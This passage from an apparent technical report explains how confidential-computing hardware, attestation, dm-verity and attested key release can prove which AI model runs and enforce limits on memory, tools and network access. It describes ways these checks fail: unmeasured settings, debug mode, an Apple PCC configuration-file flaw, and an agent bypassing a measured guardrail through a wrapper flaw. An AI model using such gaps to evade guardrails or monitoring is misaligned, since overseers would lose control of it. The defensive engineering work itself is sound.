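The paper gives two ways to include a GPU or other AI accelerator, depending on whether it has its own confidential mode. An accelerator with this mode can either decrypt the data itself, with the CPU only passing on ciphertext, or receive the data from a TEE on the CPU over an encrypted link. NVIDIA's current mode works the second way, because it needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. If the accelerator lacks a confidential mode, the builder can attach it to the CPU's TEE and block other access, but the data then travels unencrypted, and the paper warns that this approach "is not airtight".

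This design would need additions to work for the summariser. The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader, so its measurement could be the same for many different models, and the builder has to tie the weights to the evidence separately. The paper also treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves connections between accelerators out of scope, although large models often need several accelerators.

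### From one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA GPUs in one server exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither NVLink traffic nor the GPU's own memory, so H100s have to go through the host to communicate securely with each other. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both.

Each GPU still has its own identity and firmware to check. If a server has eight GPUs and the verifier checks only seven, the host can replace the eighth with an altered one, which would handle part of the computation for many documents. The verifier therefore needs the expected number of GPUs and the identity of each one the virtual machine is using.

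Spreading a model over several servers is harder because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Data has to go through slower encrypted buffers instead, from one GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU and then to the second GPU.

NVIDIA extends the protected area to a whole rack with its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, which joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs with NVLink. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the CPUs and the NVLink network. NVIDIA says the platform is in full production.

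A provider could then run a very large model without sending unencrypted data between its parts, but the verifier would have more to check. Nertney and Gilson describe the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches as one trusted system. The evidence would have to show that every component is genuine and that they all belong to the same rack. NVIDIA also makes the CPUs, so there is no longer a separate signature from Intel or AMD. The customer has fewer companies to trust, but a serious failure at NVIDIA could undermine all the evidence.

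### What confidential mode costs

Published slowdowns from confidential mode range from almost nothing to more than a third. The table shows the share of normal throughput that each service lost with confidential mode on. All of the services used Intel TDX on the CPU. Batch size and concurrency both mean roughly how many requests the GPU handles together.

| Benchmark | GPUs | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
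|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | Batch size 1 to 64 | About 39%, falling to 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | Concurrency 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, compressed, with patches | Concurrency 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
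| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Concurrency 32 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Concurrency 32 | About 3% |

Some of these numbers differ from the published ones. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) divides the gap by the slower, confidential speed and so reports 17.7% and 21.1%. Schambach and colleagues report overheads that fall from 62.8% to 35.0%. Their latency figures make sense only if they divided the same way, so the table converts these overheads too.

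Some teams are more independent than others. Wang and colleagues work at Mozilla's Anonym, and Schambach's team comes from a university and companies including Scontain, whose software the paper tests. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so their very low figures deserve some caution until others replicate them.

Still, Asad and Grunseid explain the spread well. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command the CPU sends to the GPU. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model and a batch size of 8, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which lengthened the step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them together. Standard software also made the GPU wait while each new token (a short piece of text) was copied back to the CPU, and the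 patches moved that copying into the background.

Averages can hide that throughput levels off at a lower load in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues found that the larger model's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 without it. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on similar machines.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows a service more when it reads long inputs and writes short answers, as a summariser does. On eight B200s, with inputs of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.1% of its throughput when it wrote 2,048 tokens but 14.4% when it wrote 256. Reading the input requires a burst of encrypted traffic, and when the answer is short, the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time.

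The summariser can avoid this traffic by using one GPU. The model's 140 GB of weights fit in a B200's 183 GB of usable memory, leaving about 43 GB for requests in progress. Asad and Grunseid ran a compressed 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 and measured a median loss of 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length, with a worst case of 6.5%. The results might differ with the full 140 GB of weights. With 80 GB H100s, the summariser would need at least two GPUs and would lack encrypted NVLink.

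Start-up also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 to 10 GB a second over the encrypted link. At that rate, copying the weights to the GPU would take 14 to 40 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds normally. The attestation exchange adds little to that. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for a CPU and GPU together, although their verifier ran on the same host and skipped one of Intel's checks because the processor was a pre-production model.

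## Tying the model weights and settings to the measurement

The five registers in the Intel example cover everything from the firmware to the summariser program, but not the 140 GB of weights. The program reads the weights from a disk after the machine has started, and the host operator usually controls that disk. So a machine could produce all the right register values and then load the 35 GB version of the model.

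Systems usually measure two smaller things at boot in place of the weights themselves, the expected root hash of the weights and the code that rejects any data that doesn't match it. A verifier who finds both in the attestation report knows that the machine can't read altered weights from that disk, even though the weights load after the hardware takes its measurement. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models inside TEEs, describes one such tool, Modelwrap, in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*.

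A builder could instead put the weights into the virtual machine's image, so that the boot measurement covers them directly. Tinfoil decided against this because most of the image is the same for every model. With the weights on a separate disk, it can maintain one image and use it with many models.

### Checking the weights as the program reads them

The simplest check is to hash the whole file, or verify its signature, before loading it. But a hostile hypervisor can supply the correct file during the check and a different one when the inference engine reads the disk again.

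One way to close this gap is to keep the checked copy where the host can't alter it. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) use a start-up loader that compares the downloaded weights with hashes fixed in a measured image. vLLM, a widely used inference engine, can load the model only if the hashes match. They also warn that anything on a disk lies outside the TEE's protection, so a builder who keeps the checked files on one has to encrypt them and detect any changes.

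The other way is to check each piece of the file whenever a program reads it. Hashing all 140 GB at every read would be hopeless, so Modelwrap uses a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. It splits the data into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one. A hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 hashes fill another 4 KB block. The tool then hashes those blocks, and continues until only one block is left. The hash of that last block is the root hash. For the summariser, the numbers are:

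```
data      140 GB / 4,096 bytes    34,179,688 blocks
level 1   34,179,688 / 128           267,029 blocks
level 2   267,029 / 128                2,087 blocks
level 3   2,087 / 128                     17 blocks
level 4   17 / 128                         1 block
root      H(level 4 block)                32 bytes
```

The four levels of hashes take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights. To check a data block, the machine hashes it and compares the result with its entry in level 1, then hashes that level 1 block and compares the result with its entry in level 2, and so on up to the root. This takes at most five short hashes. An attacker who changes a data block would also have to change its entry in level 1, then the matching entry in level 2, and so on up to the root hash, which the boot measurement has already fixed.

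### Modelwrap step by step

The part of Linux that performs this check is called dm-verity. Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files. Modelwrap applies it to a model as follows:

1. **Fix the download.** The builder names a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, together with an identifier for one exact version. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a standard layout, so that anyone who repeats the step gets the same result.
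2. **Build a read-only image.** Modelwrap packs the weights and their configuration files into a file system that allows no changes, which dm-verity requires.
3. **Compute the root hash.** A standard Linux utility builds the hash tree over the image and outputs the root hash. Modelwrap stores the tree and the image in one file.
4. **Put the root hash on the kernel command line.** The boot measurement then covers it, for example in RTMR2 on Intel TDX.
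5. **Check every read.** When vLLM asks for part of the weights, dm-verity checks each block against the root hash. It returns the data if they match and an error if they don't. vLLM itself needs no changes, so reviewers don't have to examine a modified version.

These steps block most ways of swapping the model. If the provider puts different weights on the disk, vLLM gets read errors. A different root hash on the command line changes RTMR2, and a kernel without dm-verity changes RTMR1. But the provider could attach a second disk without a hash tree and point vLLM at it, and the measurement would still contain the approved root hash. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that the measured start-up code lets vLLM load weights only from the verified disk.

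If the weights are public, a customer can repeat the first three steps and compare the root hashes. Published build records can allow a similar check of the surrounding code. The customer has to use the same method as the provider, because a dm-verity root hash differs from an ordinary hash of the same files. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to properties of large models and their data, has a similar problem. It uses one kind of hash for data in memory and another for data the program reads from disk as needed, so a reference value of one kind won't match a measurement of the other.

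### What the checks cost

Tinfoil tested Modelwrap on three models. The hash tree added about 0.8% to the size of each.

| Model | Size | Time to build the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

At the speed of the two larger builds, the summariser's image would take a little over three minutes to build, once for each version of the model. Each load also takes longer. On a fast solid-state disk, with no data already in memory, loading took about 80% longer with the checks on. If the 140 GB normally loaded in 20 seconds, it would take about 36 with the checks. Tinfoil planned to adopt Linux 6.19, which it says improves these reads by roughly 35%.

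Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed and the model runs at full speed. Nothing checks the weights again after that, so the claim then depends on the GPU's own protection. The figures are Tinfoil's measurements of its own product, but Modelwrap is open source, so anyone can repeat the measurements.

Hashing a whole model at start-up can be slow. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) took 58 to 65 seconds to hash models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the same speed and two bytes per parameter, the summariser would take eight minutes or more. Their measurement code was written in Python, though, and a tuned program would probably be faster.

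### Binding the prompt and the launch options

The root hash doesn't determine how the engine uses the weights. Some engines can round the weights while loading them, so a provider could keep the full 140 GB file on the verified disk and run a less precise version of the model by adding one launch option. Every disk read would still pass verification. Another option limits the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. With a low limit, a service that trims long documents to fit might summarise only the first 60 pages of a 90-page contract. Tinfoil suggests that a provider might vary settings like these with traffic.

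The measurement therefore has to include the options too. In the Intel example, start-up code hashed the program's settings into RTMR3. Many services instead run their programs in containers, packages that hold a program and its libraries. Other software starts these containers after boot. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how one system, Confidential Containers, makes the attestation report cover them.

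When the virtual machine launches, the host puts the hash of a container policy, which lists the container images that may run, into a field of the attestation report. A program inside the virtual machine, the policy engine, hashes the policy it receives, compares the result with the field, and then starts only what the policy permits. The verifier checks the launch measurement to confirm that the policy engine is the expected one, checks the field against the hash of the approved policy, and checks that the policy names the right container image. The host could still supply a lax policy, but the hash in the report would then not match the approved one.

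Shiina and colleagues use the same system to cover start-up commands and the storage each container can reach. For the summariser, the start-up command could set the context length, the numerical precision and the location of the weights.

A system prompt that never changes can go into a file in the measured image. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* includes the prompt template in the measurement, along with the rubric, the weights, the inference program and security settings. The grant agency signs a list of the approved hashes when it adopts its policy and stores the list in a public log, so it can't later claim it approved a different prompt.

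### Signing the prompt, document and summary together

A boot measurement doesn't show which document produced a particular summary. Duddu and He's design adds this link. Code inside the TEE signs three values, which for the summariser would be:

```
model    s1 = Sign(H(weights), nonce)
input    s2 = Sign(H(document), nonce)
answer   s3 = Sign(H(prompt, s2, s1, summary), nonce)
```

The third signature covers the other two, so nobody can attach the summary to a different model or document without invalidating the signature. A clinic can hash its own file and compare the result with the signed hash. If software outside the TEE had added a sentence to the file before it reached the TEE, the hashes would differ.

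The clinic also needs the prompt to recompute the last hash. Duddu and He assume that a provider that keeps its prompt secret publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash. The builder would then have to use that hash in the formula instead of the prompt. A plain hash would not hide a prompt as short as "Summarise this document", because anyone could hash likely prompts until one matched. Adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing prevents this.

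The signatures add little delay. Duddu and He tested three models on an Intel TDX machine with an H100, using questions about a private document. Measuring and signing added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time when the hardware signed each time. They also tried having the hardware attest once to a key created inside the TEE, which then signed everything else. This reduced the added time to between 0.003% and 0.005%.

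The signatures are only as trustworthy as the code that makes them. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing requests to a model and its responses, does not require a TEE. Its specification states that the signatures don't prove which weights ran or rule out hidden prompts. A dishonest provider could sign a false record, and the customer would learn only who signed it.

### Settings that the evidence can miss

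Duddu and He's three signatures don't cover the sampling settings, which control how the model chooses among possible next tokens, or the limit on the answer's length. A verifier would have to find both in the measured code. A low limit could cut off a summary just before the part about the contract's payment deadline, and all three signatures would still verify.

Builders can easily miss other settings as well:

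| Setting | A change that the root hash of the weights would not show | Where to bind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and answer length | A new default, or a value sent with the request | Measured code, or the signature on each answer |
| Numerical precision | An option that rounds the weights during loading | Start-up command |
| Chat template, the fixed text placed around each request | An option that selects another template with extra instructions | Start-up command and read-only image |
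| Adapter, a small set of extra weights | A file that changes the model's behaviour and leaves the main weights alone | A hash of its own, and code that loads no others |
| Environment variables | An option that the engine reads from outside its start-up command | Container policy |
| Gateway | Software outside the TEE that edits the document | Signature on the input |

Duddu and He hash the adapter together with the main weights. Shiina and colleagues check the configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. The *Agent Manifest SDK*, a software package for attesting to AI agents, covers ten items, including tool descriptions, stored memory and the documents an agent can search. A hash of an empty tool list would not prove that the summariser has no tools, because other code could still add one.

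### Weights that the provider keeps secret

Many commercial providers don't publish their weights, so a customer can't repeat the Modelwrap build. The provider can still build the image, and the attestation report will cover its root hash. Customers can then confirm that the model is the same as last week's, or the same as the one another customer gets.

A verifier in this position confirms only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", as Imamura puts it, and can't tell what the model is. The provider could have published the root hash of the 35 GB version on the first day and called it the full model.

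As with secret code, an auditor can test the model in confidence and publish its root hash for customers to compare. Any change to the files produces a new root hash, so the auditor has to review every update, including harmless ones.

Imamura proposes a way for outsiders to learn about the secret file without seeing it. A public test program runs inside a TEE, reads the file and produces a signed statement of the file's hash and the test result. For the summariser, the test could record the number of parameters and their precision, which would expose the 35 GB version. An attested conversion could similarly link a rounded model to its original. Imamura's design allows for weights, but the prototype only runs a security scanner on Python code. A provider could also run many tests and publish only the favourable results, so Imamura advises relying parties to specify in advance which tests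 they require.

### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

A provider with secret weights also has to protect them from whoever runs the machine. It can encrypt them and use a key service that checks attestation reports before releasing the key, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. Tinfoil combines disk encryption with dm-verity because encryption hides the weights but doesn't let customers verify which ones the machine loaded.

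The key service has to identify the program precisely. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a problem the company had with Kubernetes. The attestation report covered the machine at launch, but Kubernetes starts containers later, so two different containers on one machine had the same report. If the key service had relied on that report alone, any container on the machine could have requested another container's key, including one written to copy a model's weights.

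Confidential AI therefore gave each program its own identity. A container with the wrong image, or with the right image but different launch options, now gets the encrypted disk but not the key. This could stop a provider from quietly shortening the summariser's context length, as long as the provider can't change the key service's rules on its own.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging each use of the key so that the owner can trace illicit decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until an approved machine needs to load the weights.

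### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for specifying when a key service may release a model's key. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the format is meant for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure. Otherwise, once the weights are there, the builder has no technical way to enforce its contract.

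The manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving software and specifies the hardware evidence a machine must supply. The builder and the custodian, which operates the key service, both sign the manifest.

As in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key service encrypts the model's key so that only the attested program can read it. The machine's evidence must include a response to a single-use challenge and, if the policy requires it, a GPU report. The service compares the measurement with the manifest's approved list before releasing anything.

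In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains that the key service must know beforehand which manifest to trust, because otherwise an attacker could write a manifest that approves malicious software, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request. The permission also expires, so the machine must renew it on schedule or stop serving the model and erase the key.

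The public demonstration tests only a small part of this. It runs the key service and the model's side in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder for the key. In Siddique's run, the approved measurement unlocked the placeholder and a changed measurement did not. This shows that the program applies the list correctly, but it doesn't test whether real hardware would keep the key secret or a real machine would erase it on time.

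Pogorelec reports that the 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers, so the design probably works on real machines. Builders would still have to test it on the hardware they plan to use.

Even on real hardware, an attacker with an extracted signing key could obtain the model's key. Approved serving software could also still export the weights if it has a function for doing so.

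## Enforcing limits on memory, tools and network access in measured code

Attestation shows which code a machine has loaded but does not restrict what that code does, so the summariser's three limits hold only if the code enforces them. The builder has to put each limit somewhere the measurement covers and where a reviewer can find it.

Leaving a feature out of the image usually makes review easier than disabling it. A reviewer can confirm from a list of files that the image contains no e-mail program, but if the program is present and a setting turns it off, the reviewer also has to find everything that could change the setting.

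### No memory between requests

Storage is the simplest limit to enforce. The operating system can run from a read-only file system and keep temporary files in the virtual machine's encrypted RAM. The builder also has to turn off swapping, which moves data from RAM to disk when RAM runs short, and crash dumps, which save a failed program's memory. Either could write a medical file to disk even if the summariser's own code never saves anything.

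Clearing the working memory is harder. The surest way to erase a program's memory is to end the program. The summariser can do this for the part that unpacks uploaded files by starting a new process for each document, but not for the inference engine, because reloading the weights for every request would take too long.

The engine therefore has to discard the data it derives from each document. As it reads a document, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word of the summary. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token, so a 30,000-token contract leaves about 10 GB in GPU memory. Engines typically mark that space as free when the request ends, and later requests overwrite it. The no-memory claim then depends on the engine never reading old data from a block it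 is reusing. A cautious reviewer could require the engine to fill freed blocks with zeros.

Many engines also deliberately keep some of these results so that, when two requests begin with the same text, they can reuse the first request's results and answer the second sooner. Reusing results across customers leaks information. Someone who guesses the opening pages of a rival's contract can upload them and time the response, and a fast response suggests that another customer recently uploaded the same pages. The measured launch options should turn this feature off or limit it to the standing instruction, "Summarise this document", which is the same for everyone.

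NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* advises leaving prompt and response logging off by default and giving operators signals about health, capacity and failures. But someone could change that default. A logging function that accepts only numbers and fixed error codes is safer because no setting could make it record the text of a prompt or response.

### No tools

To confirm that the model's output can't trigger any action, a reviewer looks for code that does anything with that output except return it. In a small program written for this one job, that might mean reading a few hundred lines. General-purpose inference engines are harder to review because many can recognise tool calls and some can forward them, so the builder should remove those functions or lock the options that disable them.

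The Linux kernel can provide a second barrier by letting a program permanently give up certain rights, including the right to start other programs. If the start-up code removes this right before the first document arrives, an attacker who exploits a bug in the summariser still can't use the bug to open a command line.

Uploaded files are a less obvious problem because a word-processing file can contain scripts, or links to pictures that a converter would fetch from the web. A converter that runs the scripts or fetches the pictures acts on the document's instructions, much as a tool would, even though the model isn't involved. The measured software image should contain a converter that can do neither.

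### No outbound connections

The start-up code can load a short set of firewall rules before it turns on the network:

```
incoming connection to the summariser's port         accept
outgoing packet on a connection a customer opened    accept
every other outgoing packet                          drop
```

In the Intel example, RTMR2 covers the rules if they are in the ramdisk. The kernel applies them to every program, but a program with administrator rights could rewrite them, so the summariser has to run without those rights.

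Some gaps are easy to miss. Firewall rules written only for IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, leave IPv6 open. A program allowed to look up web addresses can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. A virtual machine can also have channels to its host that a firewall doesn't control, such as shared folders or a virtual serial port that carries the kernel's messages. The builder should leave out the drivers for any channel the summariser doesn't need.

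If the weights are secret, the machine must fetch their decryption key before loading them. The start-up code can allow a connection to the key service, then withdraw that permission before the summariser accepts its first document. The provider could then claim only that the machine opens no connections after start-up, and the reviewer would have to check that the steps happen in this order.

Incoming connections also carry data in both directions. If the program had a hidden command that returned the last document, the provider could connect like any customer and collect files without the machine opening an outgoing connection. NVIDIA says the parties to a confidential deployment agree on terms that include the measured builds, allowed network paths and logging rules.

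### What can undo all three limits

TEEs have a debug mode for developers, which can let the host read and change a virtual machine's memory. On Intel TDX, the flag for this mode is in a separate field of the attestation report, so all five registers can be correct even when the host has access to the machine's memory. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves replace the image's hashes with zeros in debug mode, so any verifier that compares measurements would notice.

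Operator logins give staff similar access without any special hardware mode. Ordinary server images usually include a login service, and cloud companies often add helper programs that install new login keys on request. As with Kubernetes administrators, correct measurements don't rule out this access.

An automatic updater could replace the reviewed summariser after start-up, and the registers would not change unless the updater recorded the new program in them. To prevent this, the builder can leave out the updater and deliver each version as a new image with its own measurement. Security fixes then take longer, because somebody has to review every new image and tell verifiers to stop accepting the old one.

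Settings that a program reads at run time are the hardest to catch because the code can be what the reviewer approved. Many cloud images contain cloud-init, which fetches instructions from the host at start-up and can create accounts or run commands with full privileges. Two machines with the same measurements could therefore behave differently.

To rule this out, a reviewer must list every file, variable and network address that the software reads after measurement, then work out the most harmful value each could supply. The builder can shorten the list by moving settings into the measured image, or by having the start-up code hash them into RTMR3 before anything uses them.

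### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's server system for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, is the fullest published design for enforcing limits like these. Like the running example, it summarizes text. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that Macs send text to PCC when a user asks for a summary but proofread text on the device.

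Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that described the design in 2024, sets five requirements:

1. *Stateless computation.* PCC uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, including in logs.
2. *Enforceable guarantees.* Technical measures enforce the promises, without relying on outside components such as load balancers, which distribute requests among servers.
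3. *No privileged runtime access.* Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during a serious outage.
4. *Non-targetability.* An attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
5. *Verifiable transparency.* Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run the same software.

Each server, or node, uses Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system based on iOS and macOS. Code can run only if it is on a list that Apple has signed for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the node is running. The node has no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has defined in advance can leave it. So an employee who managed to connect to a node still could not load a tool for copying prompts.

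The inference process deletes a request's data when the request finishes. The system also periodically recycles the memory areas that handle user data, in case a bug has left data behind. At every restart, the Secure Enclave creates a new random key for the data disk and never saves the key, so the disk's old contents become unreadable.

The hardware enforces disk erasure, but Dittmar and colleagues point out that deletion after each request has to rely on software, because no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has read. They also found that PCC's responses did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's claim but can't rule out a stored copy.

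To prevent targeting, a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the request carries a credential that doesn't identify the user. The device encrypts the request for only a small group of nodes, which Apple's load balancer chooses without knowing who is asking, so an attacker who has physically broken into one node can't steer a particular person's requests to it. The summariser lacks this protection. Its provider knows which customer is the clinic, and a host operator with one compromised machine could route the clinic's files to it.

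Apple records the measurements of all PCC software in a public, tamper-evident log. A user's device encrypts requests only for nodes whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. A device may therefore trust a release before outsiders can inspect it, but Apple can't later remove the log entry without detection.

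Researchers can run the published software on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, read the source code of some security-critical parts and claim rewards for flaws they find. But Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple has not released all the source code, and that outsiders can't rebuild the programs to confirm that they come from the published source.

The published source code checks the signature on a token that entitles a device to use PCC. In one experiment, the researchers replaced that signature with zeros, and PCC still answered, so the servers did not behave as the published code indicated. An attacker would also need a second, valid token, so the gap did not open PCC to everyone.

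PCC now also handles more than simple requests. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates a revision of Apple's security guide to 7 July 2026. The revised guide's contents list, which ConductAtlas captured, includes an agent that coordinates tool calls across nodes and another that keeps "bounded cross-request state" during a conversation. It also lists a chapter on settings that can change while a node is running and an appendix on the programs that read them.

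So a provider could not prove the summariser's limits just by building on a system like PCC. The reviewer would also need to know which application was running, whether it could reach the tools and what its bounded state could contain. The appendix does partly resolve the question of run-time settings, which other providers often leave to the reviewer.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* applies the same five requirements to machines in Google Cloud that use Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Because Apple doesn't own these machines, it includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base, and extends its rules on staff access and publication to them, rather than relying on the confidential virtual machine alone. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the evidence must come from hardware made by at least two independent vendors. Apple said it would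 phase in the full protections during a preview in summer 2026.

### A configuration file outside Apple's measurements

Even in this design, an unmeasured file could change what a node did. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security firm Sentry, describes a flaw that let an attacker place files on a node's writable data disk during start-up. One such file could switch on a logging service and make it send its records to an outside server. Apple paid one of the firm's researchers $150,000 for the finding.

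The records contained metadata about requests, such as identifiers, response times and token counts, which show roughly how long a prompt was. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, Apple's attestation covered the approved software but not writable files that affected its behavior, so an altered node looked the same as a clean one. The random disk key didn't help, because the files arrived during start-up and survived the partial restart at the end of it.

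The researcher demonstrated the flaw only in the Virtual Research Environment, not on live servers. In MITRE's public vulnerability record, *CVE 2026 20685* (2026), Apple says that the risk is limited to attackers with a privileged position on the network and that PCC release 5E290.3 fixes the flaw.

The summariser's measured firewall would have blocked the logging service's connection. This is a good reason to enforce the network limit in the kernel even if a reviewer finds no code in the summariser that opens connections.

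### A measured wrapper around a private agent

Apple decides what runs on every PCC node and publishes the software. Other developers may want to keep an AI agent private while proving that a safety filter, or guardrail, checks what the agent does. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* offers a way to do this by measuring only the part that enforces the rules.

An open-source wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings. The TEE measures the wrapper as it loads. The developer's agent is loaded afterwards as a secret input and isn't measured. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls then pass through the wrapper. The wrapper hashes each response together with the user's message, and the TEE signs that hash along with the wrapper's measurement. The user can recompute the hash and check the measurement against the public code.

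A wrapper of this kind could serve as the single reviewed layer that the overseer of 200 automatically written services needs.

The researchers tested the idea with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. As guardrails, they tried Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

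| Step | Time in the enclave | Time on an ordinary machine | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

According to the paper, the 25% to 38% delay came from encryption and the network proxies an enclave needs. Individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. Producing the signed document added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

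The enclave's machine cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary machine that could run the agent without an enclave, which cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. Most of the difference comes from memory, because an enclave has to hold the whole guardrail system, including a Linux kernel, in RAM. The ratio would be much smaller for a summariser that already needs an expensive GPU server.

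To test for tampering, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. Verification caught every change. Working hashes and signatures should give this result, so the tests mainly confirm that the researchers implemented them correctly. None of the tests involved an agent attacking the wrapper from inside.

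The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.56 for unsafe content, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (59% of the content it flagged was unsafe) and recall (it caught 54% of the unsafe content). A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and look for ways past it. The paper therefore warns developers not to advertise a valid proof as proof of safety.

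The experiment did not attest any model. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an external API, and even Llama Guard 3 ran on another company's service. The measured code determines which services the wrapper contacts and can check that it has reached the real ones, but the user has to trust those companies to run the models they name. An operator who promises that a summariser makes no outbound connections would have to run its model inside the TEE.

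The paper also warns that an agent loaded after the measurement could bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the wrapper lets it run commands inside the TEE. The attestation report would still show the approved wrapper. The paper suggests admitting only prompts and similar text that the machine can't execute, and fixing every vulnerability in the wrapper.

This remedy limits what a developer can keep secret. A developer whose agent uses custom tools would have to move the tools' code into the measured wrapper, where anyone could read it, or do without them. Text can also lead an agent to misuse whatever tools the wrapper provides, so the wrapper should not include a command line. The summariser's provider would lose little, because it could still load a secret system prompt late. The prompt would not weaken the three limits, because the measured code would contain no tools, storage or outbound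 connections for it to use.

### The summariser's limits in the measured image

The table applies these requirements to the summariser on Intel TDX, with its operating system in the ramdisk and its program and settings in RTMR3.

| Limit | What enforces it | Where the evidence covers it | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored copies | Read-only file system, temporary files only in RAM, no swapping or crash dumps | RTMR1 and RTMR2 | A writable disk, or a log that accepts free text |
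| Nothing left after a request | A new process for each upload, and an engine that clears or safely reuses its cache | RTMR3 | An engine bug that exposes old cache blocks |
| No cache shared between customers | A launch option that turns off reuse | RTMR3 | An unmeasured variable that turns it back on |
| No tools | No code that acts on the model's output, and no right to start other programs | RTMR2 and RTMR3 | A plug-in that loads from an unmeasured disk |
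| No outbound connections | Firewall rules that load before the network starts, and a summariser without administrator's rights | RTMR2 and RTMR3 | A host channel that the firewall doesn't control, or a program that can change the rules |
| No way around the other limits | No login service or updater, no unmeasured settings that affect a limit, and debug mode off | RTMR2 and RTMR3, plus the report's separate debug flag | A verifier that ignores the flag, or start-up code that obeys instructions from the host |

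## Reviewing the code behind a measurement

A machine that boots the reviewed summariser reports the same 96 hexadecimal digits for RTMR3 every time. The clinic can compare those digits with the reference value, but it can't learn anything from them about memory, tools or network access until a reviewer has read the code and matched the digits to it. To make that possible, the provider has to publish the source code, build the image in a way that others can repeat and enter every release in a public log.

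### Reproducible builds

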